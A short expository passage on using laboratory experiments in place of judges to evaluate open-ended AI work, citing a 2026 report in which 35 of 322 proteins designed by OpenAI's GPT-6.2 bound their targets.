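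For some open-ended work, an experiment can replace the judge. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that a laboratory made and tested 322 proteins whose shapes had been designed by OpenAI's general model GPT-6.2. Of these, 35 (about 11%) attached to their targets. The laboratory could find out whether a protein worked without understanding why the model chose its shape. When most designs succeed, testers can move to harder targets.
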